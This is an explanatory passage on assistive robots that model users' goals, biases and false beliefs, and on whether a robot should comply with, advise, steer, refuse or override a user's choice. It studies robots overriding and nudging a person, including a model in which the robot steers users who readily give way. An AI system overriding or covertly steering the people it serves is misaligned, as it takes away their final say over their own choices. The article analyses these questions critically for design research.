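# Respecting Human Autonomy When a Robot Models a Person's Biases and Decisions

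## What does respecting a person's autonomy mean in a task shared with a robot?

Assistive robots share everyday tasks with the people who use them. For example, an arm on a wheelchair helps its user eat, and a powered wheelchair corrects its driver's course through a doorway. To help well, such a robot needs a *human model*, an internal description of what the person wants, believes and is likely to do. A robot with a good enough model can also predict when the person is about to make a choice that is bad by some standard, and its designers must decide what it should do then. This is a question of both engineering and ethics, because it concerns *human autonomy*, a person's standing and ability to direct their own actions by their own reasons.

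Suppose a woman with little strength in her hands is clearing a table with a robot arm, which she controls with a joystick. She steers it towards the left of two bottles, at an angle from which the robot predicts that the gripper will lose its hold. The right-hand bottle would be safe. This example is based on *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), which shows a user guiding an arm into an unstable grasp, after which the task fails. Its study uses a table with two bottles, where the user heads for the worse one. The paper gives two reasons why the left bottle might be worse: it may be too heavy, or the robot may be less certain where it stands. If the reason is the robot's uncertainty, the limitation lies in its sensors, and the woman's judgement may be sound.

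The robot can respond in five broad ways. It can *comply* and close the gripper on the left bottle, as she directs. It can *advise* her, with a spoken warning or a light on the safer bottle, and leave the choice to her. It can *steer* her, influencing her choice by means other than information or a recommendation, for example by drifting towards the right-hand bottle in the expectation that she will go along, or by making the leftward path slower. It can *refuse* and hold still until she picks something else. Or it can *override* her and pick up the right-hand bottle while her joystick still points left.

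Whether a robot is carrying out a person's choice or overriding it depends on what counts as her choice. Joystick users overshoot and sometimes push in the wrong direction, so a robot arm that smooths out a wobble departs from her command to carry out her decision. If she wants the left bottle and does not care how the arm holds it, the arm can change the angle of its grip and still comply. If she picked that angle because she wants to read the label, the same change overrides her.

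### Planning for a goal the robot cannot see

*Shared control* means that a person's commands and a robot's own decisions jointly determine what happens. Many papers call it shared autonomy. In one common version, blending, the robot predicts the person's goal, plans a movement towards it, and mixes that movement with the joystick command, usually in proportion to its confidence. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) argued in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that a robot that waits until it is confident often waits too long. In their feeding experiment, where people used a robot arm to reach a bite of food on a plate, a method that predicted the goal before helping gave help only 31 per cent of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold.

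Their alternative treats the person's goal as a hidden part of the situation, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome, and the person's reward represents what that person wants. (Javdani and colleagues work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The robot's human model contains one policy for each goal the person might have, describing how someone who wants the left or right bottle would push the joystick. The robot also keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each goal, and after every push it shifts probability towards the goals that made that push likely. It then picks the movement with the lowest expected remaining cost, averaged over all the goals and weighted by their probabilities.

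A made-up example shows why this helps early on. Suppose the robot gives the left bottle a probability of 60 per cent and the right one 40. Veering left now would leave 7 seconds of work if she wants the left bottle and 12 if she wants the right, a weighted average of 9. Going straight ahead would leave 8 seconds either way, so the arm goes straight ahead. When the probability of the left bottle reaches 90 per cent, veering left averages 7.5 seconds, so the arm veers left. In the feeding task, the arm turned the fork and moved it closer to all the bites at once, and users called this early help the most useful part because it covered the slowest stretch of the job. If the hand is already directly between two goals, however, no movement helps with both, and the arm can only wait for her. Exact solutions are also impractical to compute for continuous movement, so the robot plans each step as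 though it were about to learn the goal. It therefore never works against the user just to find out what she wants.

All of this assumes the woman is right about her goal. Nikolaidis and colleagues drop that assumption. When a person and a robot carry a table and pull in opposite directions, the table stays put, so even a robot rewarded only for speed has to take its partner into account. By contrast, with joystick control only the arm acts on the bottles, so a robot rewarded only for task success will go to the right-hand bottle whatever she does with the stick. The robot will defer to her only if it is designed to, so Nikolaidis and colleagues use a reward that penalizes every step in which the arm appears to be pursuing a goal other than hers.

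### Human autonomy, sense of agency and robot autonomy

The word "autonomy" causes much confusion in this field. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers with the word or its relatives in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 238 used it only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", 235 stated or implied a definition, and 11 referred only to human autonomy. The most common meaning by far was a robot's ability to operate without a human operator. *Robot autonomy* in this sense has no obvious connection with anyone's reasons or values.

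The term "autonomy" is also used loosely when it refers to people. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 32 years of research on how people use computers, and found that they often use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably and seldom define either. "Autonomy" comes from the Greek for self and law, and "agency" from a Latin verb for setting in motion. The distinction is worth keeping because human autonomy concerns who governs, while *sense of agency* is a feeling. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of the latter as the "feeling of control over actions and their consequences".

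Robot autonomy, the person's feeling of control and human autonomy can each change while the other two stay the same. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person operates the robot. If software replaced that person and made exactly the same movements, robot autonomy would go from almost none to nearly complete, while the woman at the table would feel and decide just as before. If a short lag were added between her joystick and the arm, the arm would still go exactly where she sent it, with no more independence than before, but she might well feel less in control of it. Human autonomy would change if someone rigged a display to show, wrongly, that the right-hand bottle was no longer within her reach, and she took the left one for that reason. The arm would still follow her joystick and she would feel just as much in control, but she would have based her choice on false information that someone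 else supplied.

People can also feel in control when they are not. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* describes someone who deliberates over several apparent options and picks one, without knowing that it was the only one available. A robot arm that smoothly blends its user's input with its own control could put her in that position. She pushes left, the arm moves left, and she never learns that it would have gone left anyway.

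A robot can become more autonomous without taking an equal share of autonomy from the person. Kim and colleagues reject the idea that 90 per cent human involvement leaves 10 per cent for the robot. A drone swarm, for example, can need close human direction and still do a great deal of goal-directed work. If the woman tells the arm to fetch the left bottle and it does so alone, she no longer steers it with the joystick but still decides what it fetches. However, Glawe and colleagues note that operators of more autonomous machines tend to lose track of the situation and become less able to take over, and this may happen to her too. It is still unclear whether a person must feel like the agent of an action to experience it as truly her own. Glawe and colleagues found only 22 empirical studies of either experience in interaction with robots, and hardly any that connected the two.

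### What counts as governing oneself

Philosophers agree on little about autonomy beyond the rough idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates autonomy, which concerns whether a person's motives are her own, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them. It also separates *basic* autonomy, the status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. Most adults have basic autonomy, and it is a barrier to unchecked paternalism (interference with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good). The woman still has this status after one poor grasp, even though she needs a robot arm to clear her table.

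Harry Frankfurt held that a person acts autonomously when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that, on a strict version of this approach, even an addict with an irresistible craving governs himself if he has no objection to the craving, but not if he would rather resist it. According to Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), Gerald Dworkin's account has two conditions. The person must identify with her desires and values after critical reflection, and the influences on that reflection must not make the result alien to her. Dworkin called the second condition procedural independence.

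For both philosophers, how far an override violates the woman's autonomy depends largely on why she is going for the left bottle. If she is flustered and would disown her hurry, an arm that stops her thwarts a motive she does not endorse, and the violation is slight. If she is practising difficult grips because she wants to get better at them, an override defeats the motive she endorses. Steering her by playing on her embarrassment would fail Dworkin's condition even if she later approved of the outcome. The robot registers only the movements of a joystick, which look much the same in every case. Relying on endorsement also raises a philosophical difficulty, because manipulation can shape a person's reflection as easily as her desires, so each endorsement seems to need a higher one to validate it. The usual response is to add conditions, like Dworkin's, on how the reflection came about.

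Joseph Raz focused on what a person is in a position to do. In *Taking Raz Seriously*, Penner summarizes Raz's conditions for an autonomous life as the capacity for autonomy, an adequate number of significant options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed him or is interfering with him, yet he cannot lead his life on his own terms because his remaining choices are trivial. By this standard, the arm is a large gain for its user, and an arm that waits half a minute before helping gives her less than it could. Losing one bottle on one evening hardly reduces her significant options, but a policy of never lifting anything the robot rates as risky comes much closer to violating her autonomy.

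Raz also held that bad options contribute nothing to the value of autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this claim is too strong, and Wall disputes it too. Wall understands bad options as immoral ones, so even if the claim were true, it would not permit a robot to take away a clumsy grasp, which is only imprudent. He also describes a person who has no control over what she gets but always gets what she would have chosen. Her life conforms to her values, but he thinks it is still deficient because she does not shape it. A robot with a perfect human model could do this to the woman operating it by delivering every bottle before she touched the stick.

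Relational accounts, developed by feminist philosophers, hold that people become and remain self-governing among other people. Causal versions say that relationships and social conditions help or stunt a person's capacity for autonomy, while constitutive versions say that they are part of what autonomy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes the hardest case for endorsement views, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who subordinates her wishes to her husband's in everything and seems wholehearted about it. A robot user might similarly let the arm choose after months of being corrected, and be content. She passes Frankfurt's test. A relational theorist would ask how she came to think so little of her own judgement, and on some versions self-trust is a condition of having one's own point of view. The violation would then lie more in the pattern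 of unexplained overrides than in any single grasp. Because relational theorists deny that autonomy requires self-sufficiency, their view also counts in the robot's favour where the arm and the people who set it up support her decisions.

Psychologists came to the subject through well-being. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's *self-determination theory* counts autonomy among three basic psychological needs, alongside competence and relatedness. Glawe and colleagues describe it as a need to experience willingness and to act in ways that feel authentic and self-endorsed. People whose need goes unmet feel conflict and pressure. This experience differs from the sense of agency. The woman could feel that her hand controls the arm and still feel pressured, or she could fully endorse something that the arm does by itself. A trusted employer who shares the staff's goals can give clear instructions without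 frustrating their need for autonomy. By the same reasoning, a refusal with a rationale she accepts might do less harm than compliance after three rounds of nagging.

These accounts mostly concern motives and circumstances, and little in them applies to the robot's five responses. A more useful distinction comes from the philosopher David Enoch, who in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023) separates *sovereignty*, having the final word, from *non-alienation*, living by one's deep commitments. He imagines being on a diet that matters to him and giving in to a dessert, until his son takes the plate away. The son brings his father's life closer to his father's commitments but deprives him of the final word. A robot that overrides the woman at the table does the same to her, at least if she cares about keeping the bottle unbroken. If it complies with her slip instead, she keeps the final word,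 but the robot acts against what she cares about. A refusal also removes her say over the left bottle, though she can still choose another.

It is harder to say which of the two values steering threatens. Enoch imagines a customer who keeps kosher but struggles to resist bacon, and a cafeteria owner who moves the bacon away from eye level. The customer can still take it, and he ends up living by his commitments, so both values seem safe. Enoch argues that the owner has broken the connection between them. The customer no longer keeps kosher *because* the choice was his, and an accurate explanation has to include what the owner did. If the arm's drift explains why the woman finished with the right-hand bottle, her choice has the same defect. Advice that gives her reasons can preserve the connection. Enoch concludes that every nudge compromises autonomy to some degree, not that every nudge is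 wrong. The choice of a bottle rarely reflects a deep commitment, so in a dispute over a single grasp, the argument probably has to rest mostly on sovereignty.

### Help and interference from the same model

Nikolaidis and colleagues include adaptability in their human model, defined as the probability that a person will switch to the goal the robot seems to be pursuing. When the estimate is low, the robot goes along with her to keep her trust. When it is high, the robot heads for the right-hand bottle and counts on her to follow. This can benefit her, since she may not have known that the right-hand bottle was the better choice. But adaptability measures how readily she gives way, not what she wants, so a robot that acts on it steers the people who give way easily.

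Ordinary goal prediction has the same double use in a milder form. A robot arm that predicts which bite its user wants can turn the fork before she has shown her choice. The same prediction lets it detect early that she is heading for something it rates as a mistake, and act before she has committed herself. Making the human model less accurate would protect her poorly. She would again wait half a minute for help and be able to do fewer things, and a robot that pursued only task success could still ignore the joystick. Better predictions let the robot do more for her and more in her place, but they don't determine how much her own choice should count.

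## How does a robot model a person's decisions and biases?

The robot's policies for predicting the woman's joystick movements usually start from the choice that would best serve her goal and then add some form of error. If she errs in a consistent direction, she has a *bias*, a systematic departure of a person's choices from what would best serve their own goals, as judged by some stated standard. Researchers have catalogued about 200 biases, and *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) picks out 20 that matter for AI systems, including a pull towards immediate rewards and an aversion to risk. It also points out that none of the models in an earlier survey of human-machine interaction represented biases explicitly. The human models that researchers have tried with robots still cover only a few biases.

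### Choosing the better option more often

A *noisily rational* person chooses better options more often, but not always. If V(a) is the value of option a to her, the probability that she picks it is

P(a) = exp(V(a)/β) / Σ exp(V(b)/β),

where the sum runs over every option b open to her. A larger β means more random choice. With two options worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, she picks the better one with probability 2.718/(2.718 + 1), or 73 per cent. With β = 0.5 the figure is 88 per cent, and with β = 5 it is only 55. (Many papers multiply by a "rationality" parameter instead of dividing by β. This is the same model with the number inverted.)

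In shared control, V usually scores a single joystick movement. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses how much closer the movement brings the system to a goal, minus a penalty for effort. Suppose a leftward push scores 1 for someone who wants the left bottle and 0 for someone who wants the right one, with the values swapped for a rightward push. If the robot starts at 50 per cent for each bottle and β is 1, one leftward push raises the probability of the left bottle to 73 per cent and a second raises it to 88. If β is 5, two pushes raise it only to 60. A β that is too small therefore makes the robot treat a slip of the hand as strong evidence, and one that is too large leaves it undecided long after the person has made her goal clear. Even so, methods that learn from human feedback normally treat β as fixed, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026),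 which describes this model as the standard one for human decision-making.

The model works less well when options resemble each other. It is based on an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed for choices among distinct options, but the possible paths of a robot arm are not distinct in this way. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of two equally good routes, one to the left and one to the right, each with a probability of 0.5. If the designer adds two more routes on the right that barely differ from the first, each of the four gets a probability of 0.25, so the probability of going left halves although nothing about the person has changed. The paper proposes a variant of the model that limits such errors.

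A more serious problem for modelling bias is that the formula always makes the better option more likely, so it can't represent a systematic tendency to choose the worse one. If someone takes the worse option nine times in ten, the model's closest fit is to treat her choices as random, unless the robot concludes that she values that option more. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a smoker who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

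### Wanting it now

Evans and colleagues replaced some of the random error with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward that arrives after t steps is worth its full value divided by 1 + kt, where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 5, and a proper meal worth 8 comes three steps after the doughnut. Five steps before the doughnut, the meal is worth 8/9 = 0.89 and the doughnut 5/6 = 0.83, so the person prefers the meal. One step later, they tie at 1. At the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the meal 8/4 = 2, so the person who set out for the meal eats the doughnut. Discounting by a fixed percentage per step can't produce this reversal, because each step closer multiplies the value of both rewards by the same factor.

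People with the same k can behave differently, depending on whether they foresee the reversal. Evans and colleagues simulate a small town in which a "naive" agent, Alice, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café and goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. Beth, a "sophisticated" agent with similar preferences, predicts that she would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A powered wheelchair that assists with steering would undo Beth's self-control if it treated her detour as an error and put her back on the short route.

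To work backwards from a route, Evans and colleagues' program considers many possible agents, each with its own preferences, beliefs, k, level of noise and type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting), and raises the probability of those that would have walked that route. From Alice's route it infers that either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café slightly more than the doughnut. When 120 people rated explanations of the same routes, they also rated temptation highest, but they had already seen the agent favour the café on other days. In another test, the agent went to a doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 participants agreed, give or take 7 points, which is hard to tell from an even split. Participants judged only a fictional character, and the study did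 not model their own choices or test whether the inferences would lead to better help.

### Distorted risk

Many choices turn on chance as well as delay. *Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, holds that people distort both the sizes of outcomes and their probabilities. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, built its later, "cumulative" version into a robot's human model. An outcome R feels like

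v(R) = R^a for a gain, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^b for a loss,

and a probability p counts as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Exponents a and b below 1 make the difference between 100 and 110 feel smaller than the difference between 0 and 10. A λ above 1 makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain. With γ = 0.6, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 13 per cent and a 95 per cent chance as about 78 per cent. Losses have their own γ, and when an option has several outcomes, the theory ranks them and applies w to running totals of their probabilities. The robot multiplies each distorted value by its distorted probability, adds up the results, and uses the total in place of V in the noisily rational formula. Unlike the plain version, this model can predict that a person is more likely to choose the worse option.

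In one of Kwon and colleagues' tasks, a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower earns 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earns 105 if it stands but collapses 80 per cent of the time, so it is worth 21 points on average. A noisily rational person would therefore slightly favour the unstable tower. Under prospect theory with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the person values the stable tower at 4.5 and the unstable one at 2.7, and so strongly favours the stable one. If a rises to 0.9, the person values the unstable tower more, at 17.2 to 14.8, because the reward shrinks less and the inflated chance of success now outweighs that shrinking. Since prospect theory can predict either preference depending on its parameters, the robot has to learn them from people's choices.

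Kwon and colleagues surveyed 30 people online about a driving decision. The driver of a rental car approaches a yellow light and can either stop and be fined for returning the car late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket if the light turns red. The light turned red either 95 or 5 per cent of the time. Most people stopped in both cases, although at 5 per cent stopping was the worse choice on average. When the stakes clearly favoured one option, 93 per cent of choices were optimal, so the participants were not simply answering carelessly. The researchers measured each model's error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when predicted and actual proportions match. The two models did equally well when stopping was the better choice, but prospect theory had far less error when accelerating was better.

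With the cups, most of 50 online participants chose the stable tower, and again only prospect theory reproduced this. Kwon and colleagues tested both models on the same choices they had fitted them to, which favours the model with more parameters. A third experiment avoided this problem by fitting the models to each of 17 people's moves in one maze game and testing them on that person's moves in another. Prospect theory still did better. Twelve of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, and 15 accepted a lower score on average to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing 10. At least ten people must have done both, which is hard to explain if each person is simply bold or timid, but makes sense if they overweight rare events.

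Better prediction also led to better help in a small laboratory study. Ten people, six of whom had worked with the robot before, built towers with a real robot arm. In 75 per cent of trials, they built the stable tower rather than the unstable one. When the arm used the noisily rational model, it reached for the cup that suited the unstable tower, got in the way and had to replan. When it used prospect theory, it reached for a cup that fitted the person's plan. The pair then finished sooner, the arm travelled less, and people rated the teamwork as more efficient, though their preference for the robot using prospect theory fell just short of statistical significance.

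The robot in this study uses its model of a bias to accommodate people rather than correct them. Whether they were making a mistake is debatable. Choosing a certain 20 points over a one-in-five chance of 105 is suboptimal only if the goal is to maximize average points, and the gamble's average is just one point higher. The model must also be given the rewards and probabilities that the person faces, and Kwon and colleagues tested it mainly on single decisions.

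Some early work has since extended the approach. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to learn how a robot should move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. In preliminary experiments with preferences generated by risk-sensitive users, a learner based on prospect theory recovered a much better reward than one that assumed people average outcomes correctly. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports a pilot study in which researchers varied the probability of a robot's actions while real participants were in physical contact with it.

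### False beliefs about how the world works

A person can also plan well from wrong premises. Suppose the woman thinks the arm stops when she releases the joystick, when in fact it coasts for a few centimetres. She will overshoot the bottle every time, although every push would have been right for the arm she has in mind. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model mistakes this way. Their person is noisily rational, with β fixed at 1, but she works out the value of an action a in a situation s from her own beliefs:

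Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + d·V(s′) over the next situations s′ that she expects.

R is the reward for the step, V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and d shrinks later rewards by a fixed proportion. Standard methods assume her expectations are correct and solve for the rewards. Reddy and colleagues instead gave people tasks with known rewards and solved for what they expected.

A robot needs to watch a person do more than one task to learn how she thinks her pushes move its arm. If it has only watched her aim for one bottle, it can explain all her movements by assuming that she thinks every push leads there. Watching her aim for several goals rules that out, because one set of beliefs has to fit them all. Once the robot has estimated her beliefs, it computes where she expected a push to take the arm and picks the action that takes it there. This still counts as complying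 with her, as it does when the arm smooths out a wobble.

The first tests used simulated users. One acted as if its buttons set the speed of a moving point, when they set its acceleration, so the point swung back and forth around the target. The method correctly inferred this false belief, and when it corrected for it, the point went more or less straight to the target.

Then 12 real people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the physics that best explained their play ran slower than the real game. Each person had 45 attempts with the correction and 45 without. With it, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. They also switched between thrusters faster, making 84 actions a minute compared with 18. Their agreement with the statement that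 their *intended* actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, even though the software was translating their commands into different ones. When the statement left out the word "intended", their agreement hardly changed.

The correction helped real people, but it is less certain that it did so because the model had identified their beliefs. It also cut the lander's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower lander is presumably easier for anyone to land, whatever they believe about gravity. The method also has practical limits. It needs practice tasks with known rewards and assumes that people's beliefs stay the same while they practise. For tasks with continuous movement, the models of people's beliefs that Reddy and colleagues fitted had at most seven adjustable numbers.

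### Forgetting

Beliefs can also go wrong during a task because people forget. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) describes a person who sees the world accurately but loses memories. In the experiments, the person forgets each stored sighting of an important object with probability θ at each step, so a sighting survives n steps with probability (1 − θ)^n. The person correctly applies Bayes' rule to the remaining memories to form a belief, then makes a noisily rational choice based on it. Losing a memory removes its earlier effect on the belief, so the model has to recompute the belief from all the remaining memories at every step.

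Zhu and colleagues tried this in a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, walk up the corridor, and turn towards the matching object at the top. With θ = 0, it looks once and leaves. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting has only a 22 per cent chance of being remembered after three steps, while the chance of remembering at least one of three such sightings is 52 per cent, and the trained agent looks for longer. With θ = 0.7, it walks back to check. With θ = 1, it guesses without looking. Under the noisily rational model, the longer look and the walk back could only be random error, but they are sensible for someone with a poor memory. A robot that hurried such a person along would stop them from compensating for their forgetting.

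### Estimating the parameters during a task

All these models have parameters that differ from person to person. One way to estimate them is to ask people questions beforehand. In the master's thesis *Bias-aware Human Decision Modeling for Human-Robot Teams*, Challa (2025) surveyed 179 participants to measure how far they leaned towards or against accepting AI help, then built models of their decisions from logs of missions with a robot. Challa evaluated the resulting guidance only in simulation.

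A robot can also estimate the numbers as it works, by keeping a belief over candidate values as it does over goals. It can estimate adaptability, a person's readiness to follow the robot's lead, in the same way. Zhu and colleagues' robot tracks 11 candidate values of θ and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the person still remembers. After 100 steps its average error was about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 90 per cent of the initial error had gone by step 45. For a user with θ = 0.4, the estimate wavered for a while between 0.4 and 0.6, which lead to similar movements.

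They then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen, or, for a larger penalty, suggest a move. It mostly did nothing for users with good memories, gave forgetful users reminders and some suggestions, and favoured direct suggestions when θ was 0.9 or more, since those users would forget a reminder at once. All of this is advice in the terms used here. But every user was simulated with the same memory model that the assistant used to understand them, and the main results show which help the assistant chose rather than how much it helped. Human forgetting is surely more complicated than a fixed chance of loss per step, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

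*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) applies the same idea to shared control. It uses level-k reasoning, in which people differ in how far they think ahead about their partner. A person at the lowest level steers as though the robot were not there. The researchers compute the robot's best response to that person, then the best response of a slightly more sophisticated person to that robot, and continue until they have five human policies. The woman with the joystick might push hard because she does not expect the arm to help, or gently because she expects it to.

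During the task, the robot can estimate the person's level without measuring their input. At short intervals, 0.06 seconds in the first test, it simulates what each of the five policies would have done to the machine and adds the gap between that prediction and what happened to the policy's total. The probability of each level is proportional to the exponential of minus its total gap, which is the noisily rational formula with errors in place of values. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all five levels.

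The first test was a standard problem of steadying an unstable system. Within eight seconds, the KL divergence between the simulated person's true mix of levels and the robot's estimate fell from 0.43–0.47 to 0.002–0.042. In the second test, the simulated person pushed the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm while the robot turned the arm's joints. The robot's estimates improved more slowly in this test. After a minute, it gave a probability of only 36 per cent to a level that the simulated person was using 83 per cent of the time.

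Ascencio Trejo and colleagues compared their robot with one that responds only to the most likely level and one that averages its stored responses to all the levels. In the first test, their robot's running cost was 40 per cent lower than the former's and 27.5 per cent lower than the latter's. It used 26 units of effort, against 182 and 122 for the others, but the person working with it used 68, against 65 and 62. A user with weak hands might not consider that better help. All three robots used the same estimate of the person, so the comparison tests ways of responding to the estimate but cannot show whether having one helps.

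The simulated people also followed the same five policies that the robot used to model them, and their mix of levels never changed. A real person who gets tired or becomes better at using the machine would be harder to model. The method has a setting that gives old evidence less weight over time, but the researchers turned it off in these tests. They also assume that the robot already knows the person's goal and that the goal stays fixed. Without that assumption, an unexpected push might reflect a different goal instead of limited reasoning, and the robot would have to work out which.

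## Can a robot tell a mistake from a preference?

Suppose the woman steers towards the left bottle every evening for a month, although the gripper often drops it. Her hand may push further left than she intends, in which case an arm that goes to the right-hand bottle carries out her decision. She may know that the right-hand bottle is safer but still grab the nearer one whenever she is in a hurry, in which case the arm overrides her for the sake of something she cares about. Or she may want the left bottle enough to accept the risk, in which case the arm imposes the robot's preference on her. Her joystick movements could be identical in all three cases, so even with a human model that predicts them perfectly, the robot can't determine whether it would be helping or imposing.

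### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. The robot observes only the policy and has to work backwards to both parts. Here are three pairs that all send the woman to the left bottle:

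| Her reward (left, right) | Her planner | What she does | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Picks the higher reward | Goes left | Bringing the left bottle |
| −1, 0 | Picks the lower reward | Goes left | Bringing the right bottle |
| 0, 0 | Goes left whatever the rewards | Goes left | Neither bottle matters to her |

The planner in the last row would send her left whatever her rewards were, so her behavior is compatible with every possible reward. Opposite rewards can also explain an ordinary act, without a chooser as implausible as the perfectly anti-rational one in the middle row. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he holds the only hand that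 could beat hers.

More observation does not solve the problem, because the argument already assumes that the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. The problem is also worse than the usual ambiguities in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of rewards from behaviour. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the frequencies of a noisily rational person's choices determine only the differences between the values of options. If she goes left 73 per cent of the time and β is 1, the left bottle is worth 1 more to her than the right, but the values could be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. The robot should bring her the left bottle in both cases. But if it gets the sign of the reward wrong, it brings her the bottle she least wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about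 the planner, no policy is safe for the robot, because for every policy there is some reward under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The same ambiguity applies to the robot's own influence on people. If a manipulative advertisement gets people to buy a product, a system that watches them may conclude that they love it. The purchases fit a planner-reward pair in which buyers rationally pursue a new reward, but they also fit one in which the buyers' reward is unchanged and the advertisement has hijacked their planner.

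### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They note that if a planner and reward fit the woman's behaviour, running the planner on the reward gives her policy. Adding a few lines to a program for the pair therefore turns it into a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

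The pairs in the table are close to this minimum. A program that already contains her policy needs only a few more lines to give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and to add a planner that picks the highest reward. Another line can negate the reward and make the planner pick the lowest one instead. The same change works on any sensible account of her, so the anti-rational version is about as simple as the original.

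The sensible account is probably longer because it has to specify where she errs and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account that treats this effect as a bias has to include its size and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The simplest pairs don't need these details because they treat either all of her actions as mistakes or none of them.

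This last step is a conjecture, supported by examples rather than a proof. The rest depends on the programming language being reasonable, since someone who already knew the right answer could design a language in which it is one character long. Measuring simplicity by running time as well as length still doesn't identify the right answer.

People nevertheless judge all the time whether others have made a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these from observing behaviour alone. A robot also needs such assumptions to tell a mistake from a preference.

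### What it takes to get an answer

Evans and colleagues avoided the anti-rational chooser by considering only people who pursue their rewards with particular flaws, such as false beliefs or hyperbolic discounting, but a walk can still have several explanations. If the noodle shop in their simulated town is closed and Beth takes a detour to the café, she may have been trying to avoid doughnuts, or heading for noodles without knowing the shop was closed. Alice, who passed up a nearer doughnut shop, may have thought it was closed or preferred the one she chose. When 71 participants explained one of these routes in their own words, without knowing the walker's habits or beliefs, they mentioned false beliefs and preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations similarly. Participants who had seen the walker choose the café before had favoured temptation, so a robot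 that starts watching on a different day could explain the same walk differently. People and the program share assumptions, but their agreement doesn't show that those assumptions are true, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than other people's guesses.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a robot could instead learn the biases from data, by training a neural network to act as the planner. Their 12 simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The researchers inferred rewards from the simulated people's behaviour, planned optimally for those rewards, and measured how much of the maximum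 true reward those plans earned.

All versions assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version, which also assumed that the person's rewards were known for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, earned 89.5 per cent on average. Another had no known rewards but assumed that people are close to rational, so it started with a planner trained to be optimal. It earned 86.4 per cent. Treating everyone as noisily rational earned 79.7 per cent, and treating everyone as perfectly rational earned 67.0 per cent.

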